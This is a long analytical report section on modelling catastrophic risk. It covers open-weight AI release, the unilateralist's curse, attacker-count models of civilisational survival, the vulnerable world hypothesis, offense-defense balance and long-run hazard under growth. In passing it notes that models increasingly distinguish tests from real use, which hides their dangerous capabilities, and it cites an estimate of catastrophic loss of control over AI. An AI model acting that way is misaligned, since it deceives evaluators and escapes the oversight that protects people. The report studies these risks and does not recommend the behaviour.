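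Sunstein's own rule also needs limits, because any loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can turn back time. His *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) distinguishes losses that remove flexibility from qualitatively distinctive losses, such as the disappearance of something money cannot replace. Option value captures only the first kind. Even if no new information were coming, so waiting had no quasi-option value, people could still have strong reasons to save a species or prevent human extinction.

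A regulator who applies the rule still has to estimate how likely the harm is, how much would be lost by waiting, and what the regulator could learn in the meantime. If nobody has a plan to collect the information, freezing the status quo can become a permanent ban without anyone having argued for one.

### Publishing dangerous research and releasing AI models

Scientists cannot take back a dangerous method once they have published it, but they can delay publication while experts assess the danger or work on defences. A group of scientific journals took this approach after publishing two studies that some people thought might help bioweapon makers. The journals agreed to seek outside advice and to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse.

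Delay can also slow the scientists who would develop a vaccine or another defence. Consulting more experts brings in more knowledge, but it also spreads the information before anyone has decided to publish it. Screening is most useful when a few trusted reviewers can judge the danger without repeating the experiment or circulating the method widely.

Companies face a similar choice with an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A company can keep the weights private and offer the model through an online service, or it can let anyone download the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can release private weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework together.

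The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why releasing an AI model for download is hard to reverse. Hosting websites can delete the model, which makes it harder for casual users to find, but determined users may already have copies. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install a correction. A company that instead runs its model as an online service can monitor its use and fix a flaw for everyone.

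A company can give up large benefits by waiting. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, and keeping sensitive data on local computers. Open weights also let more researchers look for flaws, and Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run the models on their own systems to find software vulnerabilities. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a US congressional report which found that 60% of American requests through one routing service went to open-weight models in August 2026, and that American models could cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for paid online access.

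Hosting a model before releasing its weights can preserve some of these benefits. Suppose, in the worked example, that an online service provides half of the first-period benefit and reveals whether releasing the weights would be harmful. The service yields 5 in the first period, and releasing the weights only if they are safe adds an expected 9. The total is 14, compared with 4 for immediate irreversible release and 9 for keeping the model private while testing it.

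This plan works only if hosting the model reveals the dangers it would pose once open, and ordinary use may not reveal them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says evaluators need to test what open models can do after someone deliberately retrains them for harm. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators may miss dangerous capabilities. In the example, the hosting plan would be worth less than immediate release if the tests missed more than two-thirds of harmful models. The option would also disappear if someone stole the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

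If a similar model is already available, releasing another may add little danger. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger "marginal risk" and warn that small additions can accumulate. If regulators accept any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 5%, for example, ten such releases could raise it by 63%. Each release looks harmless because regulators compare it with a baseline that already includes the risk from earlier releases.

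Governments and researchers have drawn different conclusions from this trade-off. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor models and to act as they became more capable. This keeps the choice open for future models, but not for those already released. Tse and colleagues argue for more cautious release thresholds because developers lose most of their controls after release.

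Restrictions also have risks. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government limits on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. Bengio and colleagues note that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise in which leading companies would release capable open models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would receive antitrust protection to cooperate on security. This comes close to the choice worth 9 in the table, provided the evaluations are good and failing one stops the release.

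### The unilateralist's curse

So far, this section has assumed that one person or company decides whether to wait. When several can release the same thing, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that spraying would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead.

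A harmful initiative can go ahead even if everyone wants what is best for the world. In the model, each actor estimates an initiative's value with some random error and proceeds if the estimate is positive. If each of N actors has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful initiative for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the formula for cumulative risk, with actors in place of years.

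Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly proceeding:

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one proceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

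Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when the action is irreversible. If a country could undo another's mistake, the harm might be limited to wasted effort or a struggle between them. If a release is irreversible, one mistaken actor can destroy the option that all the others were trying to preserve. In the worked example, if there is a 90% chance that someone else will release the technology during the first period, one actor's decision to wait has an expected value to society of only 4.5, compared with 4 for immediate release.

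There are several possible historical cases. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the design together and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of an elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge that decision. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

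An actor can correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before proceeding. In another version of the model, initiatives are equally likely to be good or bad, and a lone actor should proceed if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. The actors could also share their evidence, decide by majority vote or defer to an institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed it under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

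National rules may only move the problem to the international level, because the most permissive country can still allow the release. Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic actor can then block something good. A majority vote avoids both problems, but the actors must agree on who gets to vote and accept the result when they lose.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Many valuable discoveries and reforms began with people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this record as a reason to welcome unilateral action.

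The authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed dissent so strongly that some extra unilateral action helped. They suspect that scientists now face much less pressure to conform, and note that prizes often go to whoever publishes first. Ellsberg's example gives only limited support to releasing a dangerous technology, because a leaked history of a war could do much less harm than a weapon that anyone could copy.

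## Models of risk when many people can cause a catastrophe

The unilateralist's curse arises even among people who mean well. But when a technology lets many people cause a catastrophe, some of them may also want to, and one may be enough. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) uses an extreme version of this idea to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see so little evidence of other civilisations when there seems to be nothing special about ours. Cooper proposes that any species able to build rockets also has computers that can work out its own genetic chemistry, and that soon afterwards some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

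### Counting people as well as years

Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), put the idea into a formula. Let E be the number of actors able to end civilisation, and let P be the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. One actor with the means for one year is an entity-year. Civilisation gets through each entity-year with probability 1 − P, and y years contain E × y of them, so

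probability of survival = (1 − P)^(Ey).

This is the usual formula for surviving repeated risks, with entity-years in place of years. When P is small, the hazard rate is very nearly E × P. The median survival time, when the chance of survival has fallen to one half, is about 0.7/(EP).

If 10,000 actors each have a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. The cumulative risk is then about 1% after ten years, and the median survival time is about 690 years. With only one such actor, the median would be nearly seven million years.

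Diffusion makes E grow. If it grows at a continuous rate g, the median becomes ln(1 + 0.7g/(EP))/g, where ln is the natural logarithm and E is the number of actors at the start. With 10,000 actors to begin with:

| Growth in E | Median if P is 1 in 10 million | Median if P is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 690 years | about 6,900 years |
| 2% a year | about 135 years | about 247 years |
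| 10% a year | about 43 years | about 65 years |

If the number of actors stays constant, making each of them ten times less dangerous makes the median time to catastrophe ten times as long. If the number grows by 10% a year, the same reduction adds only about 23 years, because that is how long the number of actors takes to increase tenfold.

To estimate E, Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. About 1.56 million people published papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and about 180,000 of them published five or more. If P were one in ten million, the median would be about 39 years for the smaller group and about four years for the larger one. Sotos's own results ranged from decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about people's motives.

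However, authorship is a poor measure of capability. Someone can become an author by doing the statistics or by using a routine method to read a gene, and neither task is close to designing a pathogen that could end civilisation. Perhaps nobody can do that yet, in which case E is zero. The count also leaves out technicians, students and people in companies or military laboratories who never publish. It is a better measure of how many people have some relevant training than of how many could carry out an attack.

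Sotos also used the model to explain the Fermi paradox. If half of all civilisations die out in each median survival time, about one in 10^24 would remain after 80 such periods, leaving hardly any to colonise the galaxy.

Sotos reports that an earlier simulation by Cooper gave a civilisation a lifespan of about 8,000 years. But the inputs in Sotos's summary imply about a thousand attacks a year. A civilisation would suffer some eight million attacks before it ended, so each attack could have only about a one in eight million chance of ending it. This is hard to reconcile with Cooper's argument that one person's pathogen would kill everyone. An input in the summary may be wrong, or nearly all the simulated attacks may have been small. Either way, the 8,000-year figure is a poor basis for further estimates.

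### Failed attacks, copycats and smaller disasters

P is the chance that someone tries to end civilisation multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. It is easy to misread as the chance of an attempt alone, but the two are equal only if every attempt succeeds. If one in a hundred works, the median survival time is a hundred times longer than if every attempt worked, and on average 99 failures come before the first success.

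The formula ignores what people could learn from so many failed attacks. Suppose the first attack has a 1% chance of success. If nothing changes and attacks continue, one will eventually succeed. But if people respond to each failure by cutting the next attack's chance of success by a tenth, the chance that any attack ever succeeds is about 9.5%. If they halve it each time, the chance is about 2%. These figures assume that the improvements last, and attackers can learn from failures too.

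The formula also treats each actor's decision as independent, but real attackers may work in groups or copy each other. A group of five that needs all its members counts as one actor. Copying can make attacks come in bunches. If attempts that would succeed occur independently, at an average of one per century, the chance of at least one in the next hundred years is 63%. If the same number come in bunches of five, the chance is 18%, because the bunches are five centuries apart on average. Bunching therefore lowers the risk if the total number of attempts stays the same. But one attack may also inspire others that would not have happened, which raises the total. This matters most when the first attack is too small to end civilisation.

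*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies a similar approach to smaller disasters. Its model combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. In one scenario, AI systems raise the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and help them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. At constant rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic over a century would rise from 14% to 63%.

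In the same model, the expected number of additional deaths is 12,000 a year. Dividing this by the extra 0.85 percentage points of yearly risk gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An epidemic of that size would be thousands of times smaller than the disaster Sotos modelled, so the estimate supports concern about diffusion but provides little evidence about the end of civilisation.

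### Uncertainty about P can make survival more likely

Actors differ in how dangerous they are. Sotos claims that variation in P always shortens survival compared with everyone having the average value. This is true if the differences are between actors and the average is known. With 1,000 entity-years at P = 0.001, the chance of survival is 36.77%. If half of the entity-years have P = 0 and the other half have P = 0.002, it falls to 36.75%.

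The effect is tiny here, but it can be large when a few actors account for most of the risk. If one of the thousand actors is certain to attack and the others never would, the average probability of attack is still 0.001, but the chance of survival is zero.

The claim fails when the spread comes from uncertainty about a rate that all the actors share. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002. Civilisation is certain to survive the 1,000 entity-years if the rate is 0, and has a 13.5% chance if it is 0.002. The overall chance of survival is the average of the two, about 57%, compared with 37% for a known rate of 0.001.

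Plugging a best guess for P into the formula therefore overstates the cumulative risk when P is uncertain. The overstatement grows with time, because the worlds that survive longest are mostly those where the rate was always low. The same effect weakens Sotos's answer to the Fermi paradox. If one civilisation in a hundred brought its rate to zero, about 1% would survive indefinitely instead of one in 10^24.

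### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy before anyone had a defence. He again compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is now any technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed no scarce fissile material, only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

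In this imagined history, Szilard has to persuade other physicists not to publish anything that might lead to the discovery. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. The American government could ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, but the physicists who had to stop their work would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Once people started destroying cities, governments could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but some would always remain. Even after a collapse, the survivors' descendants would face the same danger as soon as they relearned how to make glass and electricity.

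The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop individuals or small groups reliably from doing things that are illegal and almost universally condemned.
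- States have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the "apocalyptic residual".

"Devastation" is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. It covers anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In a population of eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion people, which is proportionally more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic, but it leaves 85% of people alive to rebuild. Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic political changes, and he thought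 a disaster with many survivors could be bad enough to warrant them. He mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe.

To estimate existential risk, one would therefore have to multiply the probability that the hypothesis is true by the probability that people invent the technology and fail to stabilise the world, and then by the chance of no recovery. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

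### Ease and destructiveness

A weapon can be harder to make and still count as a black ball if each use does more damage. Bostrom compares two technologies that each require a year of work by five semi-skilled people. The first produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, so this technology might not devastate civilisation. The second produces a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, and he expects this technology to destroy civilisation within a few years.

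A weapon that is easier to make can do much less damage per use and still cause a catastrophe, because many people will use it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and could not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each could make a bomb and destroy one city, they could ruin civilisation without coordinating.

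The comparison shows that Sotos's formula leaves out the number and timing of attacks. E × P measures the chance of a first success, which is all that matters for the pathogen. But civilisation could survive the first few successful bombings, so the risk from the bombs depends on how many attacks occur before people manage to stop them. A hundred attacks spread over a thousand years would be far easier to survive than a hundred in a month.

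In Sotos's formula, halving either E or P halves the hazard rate. But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of would-be attackers, would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology would be. A technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people might be roughly as likely to let them kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. These possibilities span nearly four factors of ten, whereas halving the residual covers only about a third of one. Halving it would therefore prevent a catastrophe only in the narrow range of cases where the original number of attackers was barely enough to cause one.

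The two answers differ because they assume different situations. If the cumulative risk is small and known, halving the number of attackers cuts it almost in half. If there are either far too few attackers to cause devastation or far more than enough, halving their number rarely changes the outcome. Bostrom's figure applies to the second situation, in which a dangerous technology is already widely available. He thinks that while a technology still requires rare expertise, screening people who work in a particular type of laboratory could make a meaningful difference for several years.

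### Vulnerabilities that involve no spread to individuals

Bostrom uses the term "type-1 vulnerability" for the danger that arises when mass destruction becomes easy. His other types of vulnerability do not depend on ordinary people having the means to cause mass destruction.

In a type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have an incentive to cause devastation. During the Cold War, nuclear submarines helped prevent this because neither side could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a first strike. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other would attack first.

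In a type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20 °C of warming instead of about 3 °C. No single actor could cause such a disaster, and it could happen without anyone wanting it.

In a type-0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident, even though the people using it are well coordinated and careful by ordinary standards. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how experts can miss something important. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. If a nuclear explosion had been able to ignite the atmosphere, a similar mistake in 1945 could have ended life on Earth.

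### The balance of attack and defence

Sotos's formula doesn't include defence, and Bostrom's easy nukes are frightening partly because no defence against them seems possible. But defenders may improve as attackers do. In the simplest case, defences stop a fixed share of attacks. If they stop 90%, the number of actors must grow tenfold before the hazard rate returns to its old level, which takes about 23 years if the number grows by 10% a year. Stopping a larger share would lengthen this delay, but to keep the hazard rate from rising, defences must keep improving as long as the number of actors grows.

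Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when both sides increase their investment. One of their models concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The software has a fixed number of flaws. Both sides search at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. With ten flaws, and enough effort on each side to find x of them, the attacker ends up with x × (10 − x)/10 usable flaws on average:

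| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both invest more in finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because their random searches seldom turn up the same flaws. Later the defender benefits, having already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

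They find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army cannot guard a whole border, so an attacker can concentrate its forces at a weak point and break through. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually hold the entire line in strength, while the attacker can usefully fit only so many troops into one place. An attacker usually needs several times the defender's local strength to break through, so the advantage shifts to the defender.

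For this to happen, the defender must be able to cover nearly all possible points of attack. The model of software flaws assumes that the number of flaws is fixed and that developers do not introduce new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is unlikely to meet the general conditions. They raise biological weapons and biosecurity but do not model them in the same detail. Attackers who can design new pathogens may keep adding points of attack, which would favour them. Some defences, such as better air filters, could work against many pathogens at once, which would help defenders.

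Adding attackers also has a different effect from increasing investment on both sides. Suppose the defender has fixed nine of ten flaws and each attacker finds one of the ten at random. A single attacker has a 10% chance of finding the remaining flaw. If twenty attackers search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%. When one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, even a small average number of weaknesses can therefore be too many. Attackers who share their findings may duplicate less work and find the remaining flaw sooner.

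Automation could help either attackers or defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding software flaws as equivalent to more investment, so the tools may help attackers at first. But if the tools lead both sides to the same flaws, defenders benefit because they can fix the ones attackers would have used. In the long run, defenders would have a clear advantage if they could find the great majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

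A greater advantage for attack doesn't always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage, and worst off when attack has a moderate one, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. This result offers little reassurance about lone attackers, because deterrence does not work on someone willing to die, and the harm from a pathogen that kills billions would not be small.

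Bostrom proposes influencing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. But he warns that better timing will not solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence even after both kinds of technology have matured.

### Surveillance as a source of permanent risk

If defence fails, somebody has to stop attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems screen the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour, and the officers can send police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He argues that preventive policing on roughly this scale, combined with effective global governance, could stabilise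 most of the vulnerabilities he describes.

One objection is that a regime could use the same system to make itself permanent. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He describes "turnkey totalitarianism", in which well-meaning people build the system and someone else later uses it to impose totalitarian rule.

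This objection is stronger than it first appears, because permanent totalitarian rule would be an existential catastrophe, while devastation as Bostrom defines it need not be. Suppose, with invented figures, that surveillance cuts the risk of devastation over a century from 10% to 1%, and that devastation has a 1 in 100 chance of no recovery. Surveillance then reduces existential risk by 0.09 percentage points. If it also raises the risk of permanent totalitarian rule by one percentage point, that increase is more than ten times the reduction. If the chance of no recovery were one in two, the reduction would be 4.5 points, and surveillance would lower existential risk overall. People who give more weight to the lives lost in a recoverable disaster could favour surveillance even in the first case.

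Another objection is that constant monitoring could enlarge the apocalyptic residual by making more people hate the society that watches them. How much this matters depends on the share of attacks that monitoring stops. If it stops half, a doubling in the number of would-be attackers cancels the benefit. If it stops 99%, the number would have to rise a hundredfold. Resentment is therefore a less serious problem for a nearly perfect system, but such a system would also be the most useful to a dictator.

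Bostrom replies that waiting is also risky. A surveillance system would take years to build, but if someone posted an easy method of mass destruction online, there might be only hours or days of warning. He suggests building the capacity in advance but leaving most of it unused, and requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can see the data. Starting carefully in calm times might also prevent a cruder system from being built in a panic. That is possible if the safeguards hold during the emergency for which the system was built. Bostrom acknowledges that the likelihood of this working in practice needs further study.

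Bostrom also lists measures that are much more limited than watching everyone. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of people doing certain kinds of work, and suppliers could verify their customers. In Sotos's formula, these measures lower E or P for one technology at a time. Bostrom considers them a sensible place to start but warns that they protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only temporarily.

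## Models of total risk over the long run

Temporary protection lowers the risk, but whether civilisation lasts depends on the hazard rate over all future time. If H is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−H), the same formula as for a single century. Long-term survival is possible if H is finite, but a catastrophe is eventually certain if H grows without limit.

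If the hazard rate stays at 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 14%, and ten thousand years about two in a billion. If the rate instead starts at 0.2% a year and halves every 50 years, the first 50 years add 0.072 to the cumulative hazard H, the next 50 add 0.036, and so on, for a total of 0.144. The chance of surviving forever is then e^(−0.144), or about 87%.

A falling hazard rate doesn't always prevent eventual catastrophe. If the rate halves after 50 years, again after another 100, again after another 200, and so on, each stretch adds the same amount to H, because the lower rate lasts twice as long. Civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, but catastrophe would still be certain eventually.

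"Forever" here means until a natural disaster causes human extinction. Aschenbrenner and Trammell leave natural disasters out of their model and cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from them is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

### Why faster progress can lower total risk

In the simplest version of their model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Some levels are dangerous because many people can engineer pathogens, for example, and others are safer because vaccines or detection have improved. Technology passes through every level once, so one can add up the risk by level instead of by year:

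H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and speed is the rate at which A grows. The factor 1/speed is the time spent at each level. Faster progress shortens that time and leaves δ(A) unchanged, so H falls.

Suppose it takes 100 years to get from today's technology to a safe level, with an average hazard rate of 0.5% a year. This adds 0.5 to H, and the chance of getting through is 61%. At double the speed and the same average hazard rate, it takes 50 years and the chance rises to 78%. People living through the faster version might well think it more dangerous, because they would reach the worst technologies in half the time.

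If H is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, since catastrophe is certain either way. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make H finite. Permanent stagnation always makes H infinite, because the hazard rate stays at its current level. Aschenbrenner and Trammell imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

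The December 2025 version of the paper, which 2PM quotes, stresses that stagnation is safe only if current technology poses no existential risk. People dispute how much risk it poses. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019), one commenter started with Ord's estimate of about 19% for human-caused catastrophe over the next century. After removing the risks from technology that does not exist yet, the commenter arrived at 0.3% to 4%. Another replied that the 19% was not today's hazard rate, because most of it came from developments that Ord expected later in the century. If today's rate were 1% a century, mostly from existing weapons and an unstable climate, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

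Either rate of risk would eventually lead to catastrophe if it lasted forever. But at 1% a century, a 50-year pause would add only half a percentage point of risk. The argument against permanent stagnation is therefore much stronger than the argument against a pause used to make a later technology safer.

### Safety spending that rises with wealth

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's second model gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, which the simple model does not. In the December 2024 version, the hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the most that people could consume and x is the share of A that they do consume, giving up the rest for safety. New technology makes the world more dangerous, but β is larger than α, so people could reduce the danger by holding their consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

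In one model, a planner weighs consumption against survival. A poor society has urgent uses for its income, so the planner at first gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard rate then falls. This rise and fall is called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution, which can first increase and then decrease as a country grows richer.

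Whether the rate falls fast enough depends on a parameter γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, H is finite. If γ equals 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/time, as in the case above where each halving takes twice as long as the last, and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the rate levels off above zero.

The authors simulate a world with γ = 1.5, which they consider in line with the economic evidence, and a hazard rate of 0.1% a year today. The rate rises for another 25 years and then declines, eventually halving about every 170 years. In the simulation, civilisation's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The authors chose some inputs to match an existing estimate of the current hazard rate and others to make the curve easy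 to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

Technology must also keep growing faster than the fifth power of time for H to be finite, given the simulation's inputs. If it grew only linearly, catastrophe would be certain even under the best policy.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from earlier models of this kind, including Aschenbrenner's. It argues that if richer societies should give up some growth for safety, that is a reason to take safety more seriously than faster growth, other things being equal. The two conclusions are compatible, since a society could grow richer sooner and still spend more of its wealth on protection.

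### When faster progress raises total risk

The result can fail if policy does not keep pace with technology. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give an example in which the hazard rate is A × x, where A is technology and x = (1 + t)^−2 represents protective institutions that improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the cumulative hazard H is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain.

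Aschenbrenner and Trammell concede that real policy may be far from optimal, and cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that policy is far from optimal even by the standards of people who discount the future. A commenter on the 2019 draft worried that a government competing with other states might refuse to give up a dangerous technology, even if its citizens are rich, because it would bear the full cost while the whole world shared the extra safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell answer that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if such failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich sooner.

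*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers the extreme case of a world with transformative AI in which nobody acts on existential risk. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it steadily and H is infinite. A planner with γ well above 1 would almost never choose such a world, whatever growth it offered. The same preferences make long-term survival possible in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, where the planner can pay for safety.

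Transition risk can also reverse the result if haste makes each experiment more dangerous. Aschenbrenner and Trammell let the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The risk incurred at each technology level then contains a factor of speed^(ζ − 1), so faster progress lowers total transition risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and has no effect if ζ equals 1.

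According to the December 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk is then finite, but still positive as long as any state risk exists. Its abstract adds that this rate "may easily be high". To see how the two risks combine, suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stretch of technology with a state risk of 0.1% a year. Let the yearly transition risk rise with the square of speed, so that its total is 0.05 if the passage takes 50 years. These figures are invented:

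| Length of the passage | State risk added to H | Transition risk added to H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.01 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 25 years | 0.025 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 50 years | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.5% |
| 100 years | 0.1 | 0.025 | 12% |
| 500 years | 0.5 | 0.005 | 40% |

A world on course to finish in 25 years should slow down, and one on course to take 100 should speed up.

Good safety policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because rapid progress gives people a reason to spend more on protection. This works best for measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and less well for equipment that every laboratory must buy separately. The authors do not claim to have studied transition risk thoroughly.

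Their main result also concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology together. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a more selective delay, in which an AI company divides its computing power between improving its models, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at almost everything. The chance of a catastrophic loss of control during that time is 75%, a figure from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The chance could fall to 8% if the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the original path up to a year late, with all spare computing power still going to safety. But this assumes a minimum level of productivity in safety research, which Gan notes nobody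 has measured.

### An extension to spreading access

Aschenbrenner and Trammell do not work out the case where the technological frontier stops advancing but access to existing technology keeps spreading, so the extension here is this report's own. In their model, the hazard rate stays constant under stagnation. But in Sotos's model, the hazard rate is the number of capable actors times the danger from each, and the number of capable actors can grow without any new discovery, as equipment gets cheaper and more people learn existing methods.

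Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year when the frontier stops. Access then either stays fixed or grows by 3% a year, and defences may reduce the danger from each actor:

| Growth in access | Yearly fall in danger per actor | Cumulative risk over a century | Cumulative risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.5% | 100% |
| 3% | None | 47% | 100% |
| 3% | 3% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 3% | 4% | 6.1% | 9.5% |

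While access keeps growing, H is finite only if defences improve faster than access spreads. If they only keep pace, the hazard rate stays constant and the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 over time. If access stops growing because everyone who wants the technology has it, the hazard rate levels off at a higher value than it had when the frontier stopped advancing.

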